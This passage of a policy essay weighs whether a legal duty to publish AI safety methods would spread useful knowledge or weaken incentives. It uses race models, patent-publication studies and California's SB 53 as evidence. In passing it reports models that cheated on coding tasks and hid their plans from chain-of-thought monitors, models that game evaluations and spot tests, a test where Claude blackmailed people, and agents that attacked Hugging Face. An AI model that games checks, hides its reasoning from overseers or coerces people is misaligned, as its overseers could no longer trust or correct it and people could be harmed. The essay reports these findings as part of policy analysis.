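The labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* don't share safety research, but the paper's assumptions can be used to estimate how large this benefit could be. In its model, a catastrophe at any of three labs destroys what all three stand to gain, and identical labs contribute equally to the danger. A year of safety research at the usual rate reduces a lab's contribution by about 64%. If one lab made an extra year's progress and kept it secret, the danger it faced would fall by only 21%, since two-thirds of that danger comes from its rivals. If it published and the others could use everything, the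 danger would fall by 64%, so secrecy would give up two-thirds of the possible protection.

A lesser disaster could also damage a whole industry. Trout describes how American nuclear power companies came to see themselves as "hostages of each other" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, conducts research and collects the best practices it finds. The industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to the institute's members. These companies shared safety knowledge to protect themselves, but most American electric utilities were then regional monopolies, so a company that helped another run its reactors more safely wasn't helping it take customers, as an AI developer might be.

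AI companies that compete for customers have begun to talk about safety as a shared problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that discussions began after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body in July 2026. Kitson's (2026) *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* reports that the partnerships had been active for several weeks by mid-September. The companies were under growing public pressure at the time, and an announcement doesn't reveal how much technical detail they share.

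One objection is that customers pay for safety, so a company that leads in safety wants to keep its lead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research but notes that frontier developers are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors and gain market share, whatever their stated purpose.

Tsoy's model can be used to estimate roughly how much a company might lose by sharing a safety method. In the model, businesses use AI in similar products, and their costs include those of accidents the AI causes. A business earns more when its competitors' costs rise. Suppose two businesses sell close substitutes, at 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unrelated products) to 1 (identical products), and one discovers how to make accidents slightly less costly. If the other's costs fall by the same amount, Tsoy's formula implies that the discoverer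 keeps only 60% of the extra profit it would have made by keeping the method to itself. With three businesses, it keeps 43%. Developers who compete for customers would probably face a similar loss if they shared ways to prevent everyday accidents.

The desire to win could also outweigh the fear of a shared disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models labs that race through the final stages of AI development in 18 months, although a common rule serving their joint interests would extend this to 69 months. At racing speed, taking another month would reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would only explain turning down reductions of up to 0.0075, so in the model the labs must be racing mainly for the commercial prize. But the paper assumes the racing speed and the size of the prize, and uses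 them to calculate how much finishing earlier must improve a lab's chance of winning. It can't show that real labs gain this much from hurrying.

I think the argument and the reply apply to different kinds of safety work.

Customers notice frequent mistakes and can switch to a model that makes fewer. If a model goes badly wrong once in ten million conversations, a competitor can't easily prove that its own model is safer, and news of the failure may put customers off AI altogether. A developer that publishes a safety method is therefore more likely to lose from a rival's use of it if the method reduces everyday mistakes, and more likely to gain if it prevents rare disasters.

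### Safety methods that also improve the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In their 2017 paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems to pursue goals that are hard to write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games and asked which behavior was better. They trained one model to predict these judgments, then trained the system to behave in ways that this model scored highly.

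OpenAI later applied the technique to language models. It made them better at following people's intentions, which also made them something people would pay for. GPT-3, released in 2020, could continue almost any text but often failed to follow instructions. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with the technique to those of GPT-3, even though the model was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

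The same training can teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests, so nobody could have published only the safety half of the method. Publishing the method helped every developer build a better product. A company that expects its next safety idea to be as commercially valuable has more to lose from mandatory publication than one whose research only reveals dangers, for example by testing what a model knows about weapons.

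Publishing a safety method could also harm safety if it helps more companies build powerful models, or helps existing ones build them sooner. A patent study would normally count the faster spread of a useful invention as a benefit, but here some of that benefit would be a new source of danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reaches the opposite conclusion for an extreme case in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The paper warns that real releases come late, leave some research private, and also reach foreign rivals. A safety publication duty that only occasionally spread a capability improvement would be even further from this extreme case.

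Legislators would also have to decide which methods counted as safety methods. A broad definition would cover reinforcement learning from human feedback and force developers to publish commercially valuable research. Under a narrow definition, a developer could avoid publishing similar work by describing it as product development.

### What a reader needs besides the description

A competitor with a suitable laboratory could have made Amgen's 26 antibodies from the sequences in its patents. Someone who reads about reinforcement learning from human feedback still needs a capable language model, people to compare its answers and enough computing power to train it. They also need tacit skills, which are learned through practice and hard to write down, such as wording the instructions for the people making the comparisons or noticing when the training is going wrong.

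Rival frontier developers already have most of what they need to use a new safety method and may lack only the idea. A university team could understand the idea but be unable to try it on a leading model. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that people often have to study AI systems through "black-box access", seeing only the inputs and outputs. Proposals for greater access range from the training data to the model's weights, and there is little consensus on what would be enough. Many companies' terms of service also prohibit or discourage research into their models' weaknesses. If a developer published a technique for detecting deception in a model's internal activity, outsiders could test it on models with public weights, but not on the developer's own closed model.

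A law that borrowed the patent standard would have a problem, because that standard only requires a description to enable a person skilled in the field to use the method. For some frontier methods, the only people with the necessary skill and equipment might work at a few competing companies. A developer could then meet the standard with a document that was useful to its rivals and almost nobody else.

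### Methods that weaken once they are public

A patented drug works just as well after competitors have read the patent, but some safety methods depend on secrecy. For example, developers use held-out tests, whose questions are kept out of a model's training data. If the questions become public, they may end up in the training data for later models. A good score might then mean only that the model was trained on the answers, and the developer would have to pay for a new test.

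Safety tests are already becoming less reliable for other reasons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The report doesn't attribute this to publication, but detailed public descriptions of tests might make the problem worse if later models learned from them what a test looks like.

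Computer security researchers have debated for decades whether secrecy keeps a system safe. Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military codes in 1883, had already argued that a system should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. Claude Shannon later said to assume that the enemy knows the system. Hall and colleagues use "security by obscurity" for the mistake of relying mainly on a hidden design for protection. A flaw still exists if nobody has published it, and an attacker may find it before anyone who wants to fix it does.

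Openness also lets more people look for flaws. When the US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods, it requires a full public description of every candidate and invites researchers to attack it. Hall and colleagues mention an attack on one encryption scheme that also broke SIKE, a leading candidate for resisting future quantum computers. Published attacks also help other designers avoid the same mistakes. Developers of AI safeguards could benefit in the same way if outsiders found weaknesses before criminals did.

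Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can be useful. If a company builds the best protection it can and then hides the design, attackers may have to do more work. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. Most security researchers therefore favor disclosure in stages. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the developer privately, then publishes once there has been time to fix it.

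A publication duty for AI safety could follow this example, with a delay for information about unrepaired weaknesses. It could also require developers to publish a method without the details that have to stay secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an encryption system should remain secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is private. A developer could similarly explain how it designs and scores a test without releasing the questions. This wouldn't help with every safeguard, because encryption can rest on a precise mathematical guarantee, while AI developers often can't say exactly which attacks a safeguard will withstand. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have paid less attention than security researchers to describing what their protections don't cover. Until developers can describe those gaps, they will struggle to judge how much protection they would lose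 by publishing.

### Credit for being first

Science rewards discoveries without giving anyone an exclusive right to use them. Under the priority rule, most of the credit goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. Credit helps scientists get jobs, grants and prizes, so they have a reason to publish quickly. Everyone else can use the result as soon as it is published.

The forum post *Openness Norms in AGI Development* asks whether the same incentives would work for AI developers. It discusses a model by the philosopher Remco Heesen in which scientists compete on a project with several stages. Whoever completes a stage can publish the result for credit or keep it secret to get a head start on the next stage.

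Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on two equally hard stages, each worth one unit of credit. If the scientist who finishes the first stage publishes it, she collects one unit and has an even chance of winning the second, so she expects 1.5 units. If she keeps it secret, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her competitor finishes the first, which would earn her two units. Otherwise, her competitor publishes the first stage and she has only an even chance at the second. On average, secrecy earns her 1.25 units, so she does better by publishing.

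The result changes if most of the credit comes at the end. When the second stage is worth ten units, the expected credit is six units from publishing the first stage and eight from keeping it secret. Secrecy becomes the better choice once the second stage is worth more than twice the first. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* argues that AI development is likely to be like this, because the company that completes the last step towards artificial general intelligence could capture most of the value. It concludes that companies won't share all their research by default.

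The post is more hopeful about safety research. It draws on a model by another philosopher, Michael Strevens, in which research groups agree to share what they know. Sharing makes each group more likely to succeed eventually and doesn't change who is likely to win a race between them, if it helps them about equally. The post argues that AI developers who care at all about safety would gain from a pledge to share only safety-relevant information, since this should hardly affect who wins. It accepts that a company might break the pledge if a safety method also improved a rival's capabilities, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

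A legal duty to publish wouldn't change who made a discovery first, so researchers at AI companies would still get the credit. This matters if companies need to let their staff publish to hire good researchers. But a university scientist's salary usually comes from teaching or grants, whereas a company has to recover the cost of research from its customers or investors. So credit can motivate researchers to do safety work without making that work profitable for their employer.

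### Where patent evidence would mislead

Patent studies probably understate the harm of a safety publication duty in one fundamental respect. An inventor who has to publish sooner can still get an exclusive right, and one who dislikes the terms can choose secrecy. Even if these inventors continue their research, AI developers might not when rivals could copy their methods for free. Patent studies also don't account for safety methods that work less well once they are public, or for the danger of publishing those that make models more capable.

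Comparing safety methods to patentable inventions probably overstates the harm of mandatory publication where a company does safety research mainly to prevent its own accidents, prepare for regulation or earn a good reputation, because publication leaves most of those rewards in place. The same is true where a rival's use of the method protects the publisher from a shared disaster. Credit for being first also gives researchers a reason to continue. These differences matter most for research on rare catastrophes, because customers can't easily see that research and so don't pay much for it.

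The difficulty of using safety methods could bias the evidence in either direction. If few readers have the skill, computing power or access needed to use a published method, the publisher loses less to imitation than a typical inventor would without a patent. But outside researchers also learn less from it than they would from a good patent, and the readers best able to use it may be the publisher's closest competitors.

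## How much usable method a publication duty would bring out

How much a publication duty would reveal depends on what developers already publish, what they hold back, and how easily they could obey the law while explaining very little.

### What developers already publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety research without being legally required to. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay about why AI companies keep some of their safety research private, lists important work they have released. Researchers at other companies have built on at least some of what was released.

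The clearest case dates from 2022, when Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a developer writes down principles and has a model, rather than people, judge which answers follow them. Within a year, researchers at Google found that training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback for summarizing text.

In March 2025, OpenAI reported that one model could catch another cheating on coding tasks by reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. When OpenAI penalized the cheating model for writing down its plans to cheat, the model learned to hide the plans and kept cheating. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations jointly recommended that developers preserve their ability to monitor models this way. Google DeepMind researchers also published tests of whether models could evade such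 monitoring.

Borrowing is harder to trace when a company builds something similar without saying where the idea came from. In early 2025, Anthropic published a method for training filters in which a model uses written rules to generate examples of dangerous and harmless requests. That July, OpenAI described a filter for its ChatGPT agent in which a quick classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model examines them. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's paper or developed its filter independently.

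Companies have also run their tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 joint exercise with models they had already released to the public (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

These cases show that rivals read and use some published safety work, but not how much safer it made their products. Most of the cases also involve ways of testing or monitoring a model, which a competitor can try without copying the publisher's whole system.

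### What they keep private

People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much safety research it withholds. The essay quotes former employee Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI doesn't publish most of its safety work and should do more to get it out. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, and added that he may be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

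French-Owen and Gao could both be right. French-Owen saw more work on practical problems, such as abuse, bioweapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), than on theoretical ones, such as models seeking power. If OpenAI publishes most of the theoretical research and keeps most of the practical work private, a publication duty would mainly bring out practical safeguards, including some that help sell the product.

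The most specific report of a formal restriction concerns Google DeepMind. According to the essay, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former employees said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. The embargo applied to generative AI research in general, so the report doesn't show how much safety work it delayed. A publication duty with a six-month deadline would still allow this embargo.

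A senior Anthropic employee told the essay's writer in late 2023 that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. Another researcher there said more recently that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

This evidence is weak. It comes from a handful of people, several of them unnamed, and some of it was already out of date in 2025. Nobody counted how many safety projects a company finished and how many of those it published, though the essay suggests doing so as future work. Its writer is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why.

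### Why the reasons matter

Some of the possible reasons for withholding a method are commercial. A company might want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or might expect stricter regulation and want to be ready before its rivals. It might also have a technique that makes its models more useful, such as a reliable way to stop them from exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. A publication duty could make these methods public, but it would reduce the reward for developing them.

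Some methods go unpublished because researchers lack time. Under pressure to release a model, they may apply a method internally and move on rather than put in the effort a good paper takes. They may also think that a series of small engineering improvements doesn't deserve a paper. The essay's writer thinks such ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. If so, a duty could reveal a lot that companies never meant to guard, without changing their incentives much. It would still take time away from research, and a safety team of 20 that spent a tenth of its time writing the required reports would lose the equivalent of two researchers. The law could reduce this loss by accepting short research notes instead of polished papers.

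Companies may also fear bad publicity. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A company might also hide a solution that was too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for leaving it out. One commenter on the essay thought that newspapers had punished Anthropic for publishing tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, although another replied that the company had seemed to present some of Claude's behavior as intended. If every developer had to publish such findings, doing so would no longer make one company look unusually bad, but a company could still avoid the embarrassment by not running the tests.

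Some safety research is dangerous to publish because it could help people get around safeguards or build more capable models. Some researchers also worry that published descriptions of AI systems misbehaving will end up in training data and teach models to misbehave. A duty that exempted dangerous details would bring out little of this work. A company could also use the exemption to keep a capability gain for itself by calling the technique too dangerous to share.

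### Private exchange between rivals

Rivals can learn about a safety method before it becomes public. According to one essay, a former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. This may help companies whose staff live near each other, but it's unlikely to help developers in other countries much.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023, is a more formal channel. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. The essay notes that the public description doesn't appear to cover techniques for dealing with a dangerous capability once a company has found it. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate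 AI Safety Risks*, finds very few public details about how the sharing works.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that some industry bodies are powerful and independent while others are a cheap way to get good publicity. The commenter wanted to know how many people the Forum employs, how large its budget is and what its workshops have achieved. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether members exchange usable methods or mostly warnings.

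If members already share their best safety methods with each other, a publication duty would mainly help universities, smaller companies and developers abroad. The publisher would lose little to its main rivals, since they would already know the methods. If members exchange only warnings, a duty would bring out more methods, but it would also do more to weaken the incentive to develop them.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may discourage companies from sharing privately. US courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead worries that companies will avoid even safety collaborations that courts would allow, because the outcome is uncertain and a case would be expensive. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines that described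 "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

Exchanging test methods is less risky under antitrust law than agreeing to pause development, which a court could see as competitors restricting output. Felstead proposes several ways to make safety collaboration easier. Congress could extend a law that protects joint research from being ruled automatically illegal and from triple damages, or copy the 2015 exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. The two federal antitrust agencies could also issue new guidelines, and companies could ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan.

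A publication duty would largely avoid the antitrust risk, because a company that publishes a method under a statute isn't making an agreement with a competitor. But if the aim is only to share safety methods among frontier developers, clearer antitrust rules might achieve much of that without making companies give their work to everyone. The partnerships that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began in 2026 suggest that the legal risk doesn't prevent all cooperation.

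### What SB 53 brought out in its first year

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires companies to publish a safety document but sets no clear level of detail. Its first year shows how companies write under such a rule. It can't show how well a duty to publish reproducible methods would work, because the law doesn't impose one.

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its plan covers how it evaluates and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, for both the California law and the EU Code. OpenAI says this document applies the relevant parts of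 its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, which also covers internal practices beyond the legal requirements. The compliance document therefore need not describe everything OpenAI does.

Descriptions of safety practices can be accurate and still teach another developer almost nothing. In one account of its practices, Anthropic says that before releasing new models "we conduct thorough testing to identify potential risks". Anthropic also says there that it publishes some of its findings about emerging risks on two research blogs. An engineer would learn much more from the blogs, which are voluntary, than from the sentence about testing.

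The transparency reports may contain more, but much of it would probably have come out anyway. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a developer can meet the reporting requirement with a system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and test results. Leading developers published system cards before SB 53, some more than a hundred pages long. The law still helps by making it harder for a company to stop publishing this information.

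Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that disclosures under SB 53 show what a company intends to do but don't prove that its practices work. In November 2025, before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

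How detailed the frameworks should be was still an open question a year after SB 53 passed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, presents the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California makes at the beginning of implementation.

The most systematic evidence concerns how companies explain changes to their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive published versions of twelve developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. For eight revisions, the developer had also published an account of the changes, such as a list or a blog post. Zhu found 392 material changes in these eight revisions and checked whether someone reading only the developer's account would learn about each one.

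For 252 of the changes, or 64%, the account didn't say which commitment had changed and in what direction. For about half of these, it did mention the commitment or its general type. The other 118 changes, 30% of the total, didn't appear at all. Developers' accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made companies less open, but Zhu found no sign of the improvement one might expect from a law that requires companies to justify material changes.

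Zhu studied promises rather than techniques, so these percentages don't measure how much usable method the frameworks contain. Some of the changes made the text less specific. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as a substantial acceleration of AI research over the 2020–2024 rate, such as a doubling. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the company said it had sharpened its definitions. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the website that hosts it, so readers can see the company's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

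Zhu worked alone and used language models to help classify the changes and check the results, so no other person coded the changes independently. The model coders often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much more on whether it had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is probably the more reliable one.

### One safety method in three documents

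A little more detail wouldn't turn a framework into a usable method. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading AI research conference, uses an invented example that helps show why. A developer uses a written set of principles to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then tests whether the model could give medium-level help to someone making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer turns off the model's safeguards to see its full abilities, gives it 2,400 prompts, and has a panel judge the answers.

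The proposal would let a panel of reviewers examine the restricted evidence and give the public only a summary. A fully reproducible account would have to contain much more. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a technical annex with the prompts, the scoring criteria and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools or work through several steps). The table applies these ideas to the invented example and adds what another team would need to repeat the training.

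| Document | What a reader learns about the test | What a reader learns about the training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer tests for weapons-related abilities before release | The developer trains its models to refuse dangerous requests |
| Public summary | The test used 2,400 prompts, and reviewers found adequate support for the claim that the model stayed below the threshold, with three minor gaps | The training used written principles |
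| Reproducible account | The prompts, scoring criteria, scaffolding and exact model version | The principles, the training examples or how to generate them, the training settings and how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests |

A rival could copy the refusal training from the third document. The summary would help it much less, because it would have to work out the details itself. But if the rival were choosing between ten ideas, the summary might save it some time by showing that this one is worth trying.

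The example also shows that a law could require enough detail to reproduce a safeguard without requiring the same for its test. Under the proposal, the prompts would stay restricted, but qualified researchers could apply for access. Another team could use the training method immediately, but only approved researchers could repeat the weapons test.

### Complying without explaining much

The two-lab model assumed that a publication duty would raise the share of a rival's research that each lab can use from 0.2 to 0.8. If companies complied in ways that raised it to only 0.3, labs would keep more of their incentive to do research, but outsiders would miss most of the benefit. In the version where labs also value a lead at 0.5, total research would fall by 15% instead of 56%. The outsiders' stock of knowledge would rise from 56 to 71 instead of to 99.

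The simplest way to reveal little is to write vaguely, and another California law, on training data, shows how a statute can encourage this. It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they use to train generative AI, covering twelve categories of information. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* notes that the law doesn't define how detailed the summary must be, and that developers fear rivals could use a detailed one to copy their training strategies. Without a clear standard, developers with that fear have a strong incentive to disclose as little as they can defend.

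A duty to publish safety methods could avoid this by requiring enough detail for another team to get consistent results. Another team would then have to try the method, because an official might read a training recipe without noticing that it left out an essential step. Only a team with a suitable model and enough computing power could discover the omission. The state might need to pay an independent evaluator to test a sample of methods, or give the evaluator access to the developer's own systems.

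Redaction would be harder to deal with, because the same details can be both commercially valuable and important for safety. The best-documented disputes concern outside evaluators rather than SB 53. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that its past evaluators decide what to publish. OpenAI said it normally redacts confidential information but wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

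OpenAI redacted a report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, on how agents running on its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The two groups said they also changed the report's structure and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this influenced what they wrote and redacted.

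Later arrangements have similar limits. In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organizations, including Apollo Research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, among other reasons. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving developers only narrow rights to redact and having evaluators explain whether any redaction affects their conclusions. It notes that METR's broader report on frontier AI risks left out some supporting context without marking every omission.

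These safeguards suit a report about risk better than a report about a method. Without explaining how a filter works, an evaluator can report that it is weak and that the redactions don't change this conclusion. If a developer redacts the same details from a published method, another team may have nothing left to use. A law meant to spread methods would therefore have to limit trade-secret redactions much more strictly than SB 53 does, or let them expire after a fixed time.

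A company could also avoid publishing by calling safety research something else. The essay raises this possibility in a footnote but gives no example of a company that has done it. Relabeling would be easiest for work that also makes models more capable. A commenter on the essay says this includes scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check), which the commenter says makes up much of the safety research at AI companies.

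The essay suggests that independent third parties might decide what companies must publish. They could compare a company's claims with what it tells other authorities. Under the EU Code, for example, a signatory must describe to the AI Office every safety mitigation it has implemented. It would struggle to explain why the same technique wasn't a safety method in California, but Californian officials would first need access to the confidential European file. A company that relabelled a safety method to avoid publishing it would also lose some public credit for its safety work.

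Companies would find it much harder to relabel a test for bioweapons knowledge or a study of how models deceive their developers, and they would lose less by publishing such work. But if Gao is right about OpenAI, companies may already publish much of their work on extreme risks. The practical safeguards that French-Owen described are more likely to be private, and companies could more easily redact or relabel them. A loosely written duty might therefore reveal very little that is both new and usable.

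## Whether earlier publication of patents helped other inventors

In November 2000 the United States began publishing detailed descriptions of inventions much sooner. Economists have used the change to measure how much other inventors gain from earlier publication, and to test the objection's second premise, that people who can read others' methods do less research of their own.

### What the American Inventors Protection Act changed

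The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted a patent, which in 2000 took about three and a half years on average. If the office rejected an application or the applicant withdrew it, nobody else ever saw the description. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 (AIPA) required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing, as most other countries already did. The rule covered applications filed on or after November 29, 2000.

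Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the plan for early publication, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle the flow of new inventions. Supporters in Congress said that American researchers were wasting money on duplicate work because they couldn't find out what their foreign competitors were doing until a US patent came out.

Congress responded to concerns that early disclosure would harm small inventors by letting applicants opt out of publication if they gave up patent protection abroad. Applicants who did not opt out gained a provisional right to claim a reasonable royalty, once the patent was granted, from anyone who had used the invention between publication and grant. This right applied only if the granted claims, which define what a patent covers, were substantially identical to the published ones.

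Between 2000 and 2003, applicants used the exception for only 8.6% of the applications that became patents. The publication rule also made no difference to applicants whose patents the office granted within 18 months.

### Comparing US patents with their European twins

The dot-com crash changed what companies invented, and it began in the same year that AIPA's publication rule took effect. A simple comparison of patents from before and after the rule would therefore mix its effects with those of the crash.

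Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying inventions whose applicants had sought patents in both the United States and Europe. The European Patent Office has published applications at 18 months since it opened in 1977, so AIPA led to earlier publication of the American "twin" without changing when the European one was published. The sample contains 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003 that became patents, and their European equivalents.

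The main outcome is how often other inventors' later patents cite each twin. Suppose the American twins filed after the change averaged two more citations than those filed before it, while the European twins averaged half a citation more. The estimated effect of AIPA would then be one and a half citations. Since both twins describe the same invention, a change in the quality of inventions can't explain the difference.

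| Outcome for US patents, relative to their European twins | Change after AIPA |
|---|---|
| Citations in the 3 years after publication | Slight fall |
| Citations in the 5 years after publication | +5.7% |
| Citations in the 10 years after publication | +14.7% |
| Time from filing until the first few citations | −25% to −29% |
| Technical overlap with a typical later patent in the field | +12.0% |
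| Technical overlap with the most similar later patents | −2.1% |

The fall in the first three years is probably because Hegde and colleagues counted from the day a patent became public. Before AIPA this was the day of the grant, when a patent gets a burst of attention, but afterwards it was usually long before the grant, when the patent got less attention. This difference matters much less over ten years.

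Hegde and colleagues measured citation delays from the filing date, so part of the reduction follows automatically from the new rule. Inventors who can see a patent sooner can cite it sooner. The rise in ten-year citations is better evidence that publication spread knowledge, since both groups of patents were public for the same number of years.

Hegde and colleagues argue that publishing applications in the United States made a difference, even though inventors could already read the European twin at 18 months, because inventors mostly search their own country's patents. They tested this in several ways. The effects on citations were larger when they used Japanese twins instead of European ones, as one would expect if few American inventors read Japanese. AIPA made very little difference for applications filed through an international system that publishes them all in one searchable place.

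The twin design measures the gain from making a document easier to find, so it probably understates the effect of publishing an invention that nobody could read about before. Publishing a safety method that a developer has kept entirely secret would be a bigger change for readers.

Hegde and colleagues also checked whether later inventors had switched from citing an invention's European patent document to citing its American one, but citations to the European documents didn't fall. They also found no systematic rise in companies' citations of their own patents, which fits the idea that the new information was reaching outsiders.

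The effects were larger in fields where more applicants opted out of early publication, which Hegde and colleagues treat as a sign that secrecy is valuable there. If AI safety resembles those fields, a publication duty would spread more knowledge than the average figures suggest, but the companies that had to publish would also lose more.

In the journal version of the study, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) put the average acceleration at about a year and a half, compared with about two years in the working paper. They still report more and faster citations. The journal abstract gives no percentages for these, so the table uses those from the working paper.

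### What a citation measures

A citation in a patent is a legal reference to earlier technology. It may mean the inventor learned from the earlier patent, but a lawyer or patent examiner can add it after the inventor has finished the work.

Before AIPA, many inventors probably filed their own applications before they could read the US patents they cited, at least in their American versions. On average, the first patent to cite a US patent was filed about 30 to 33 months after the cited patent was filed. The US patent office typically took about that long or longer to grant a patent and make it public.

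Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, compared patents filed just before and just after AIPA took effect, and estimated that publishing a patent a year earlier increases its citations by 12%. Citations from patents filed by specialist attorney firms grew twice as much as citations from other patents. This is another sign of professional searching, because these firms are good at searching the patent literature, and some of what they find may never reach inventors.

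Citations can also miss real use. An engineer might read a patent, learn that an approach fails and drop a project, or might borrow an idea for a product that the company never patents. Neither would produce a patent citation. So a 14.7% rise in citations doesn't mean that inventors learned 14.7% more, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

Baruffaldi and Simeth also found that earlier publication hardly changed how far knowledge spread geographically, and that the share of citations from closely related technologies rose slightly. They conclude that the gains were limited to the kinds of work inventors already followed and could absorb. If the same held for AI safety, rival developers and specialist research groups would gain most from a publication duty.

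### Whether readers did less research

In Hegde and colleagues' theoretical model, earlier publication can increase or decrease research. Knowing what others have done lets inventors work more cheaply, but it also lets them free-ride on that work. To see which effect was stronger, Hegde and colleagues looked at research and development (R&D) spending by companies listed on US stock markets.

AIPA affected some companies much more than others because the patent office was slower in some fields. Patents on transmitting digital information took about 48 months to be granted, so the law could make them public two and a half years sooner. Patents on artificial flowers, wigs and masks took 19 months on average, so the law barely changed when they became public. Hegde and colleagues gave each company an exposure score based on the usual delay in the fields where it held patents.

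Companies more exposed to earlier patent publication increased their R&D after AIPA relative to less exposed companies. Among firms with annual sales above $50 million, a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure, or about 1.4 years of earlier publication, was associated with about 4% more R&D spending. The journal version reports the same estimate. Hegde and colleagues calculate that a government would have to raise its R&D tax credit by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points to get the same result.

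The companies whose fields opened up most increased their research, which is evidence against the second premise. If reading other people's patents mainly led companies to do less research of their own, these companies should have cut theirs. The increase also fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms invest in research partly so that they can use what their rivals reveal.

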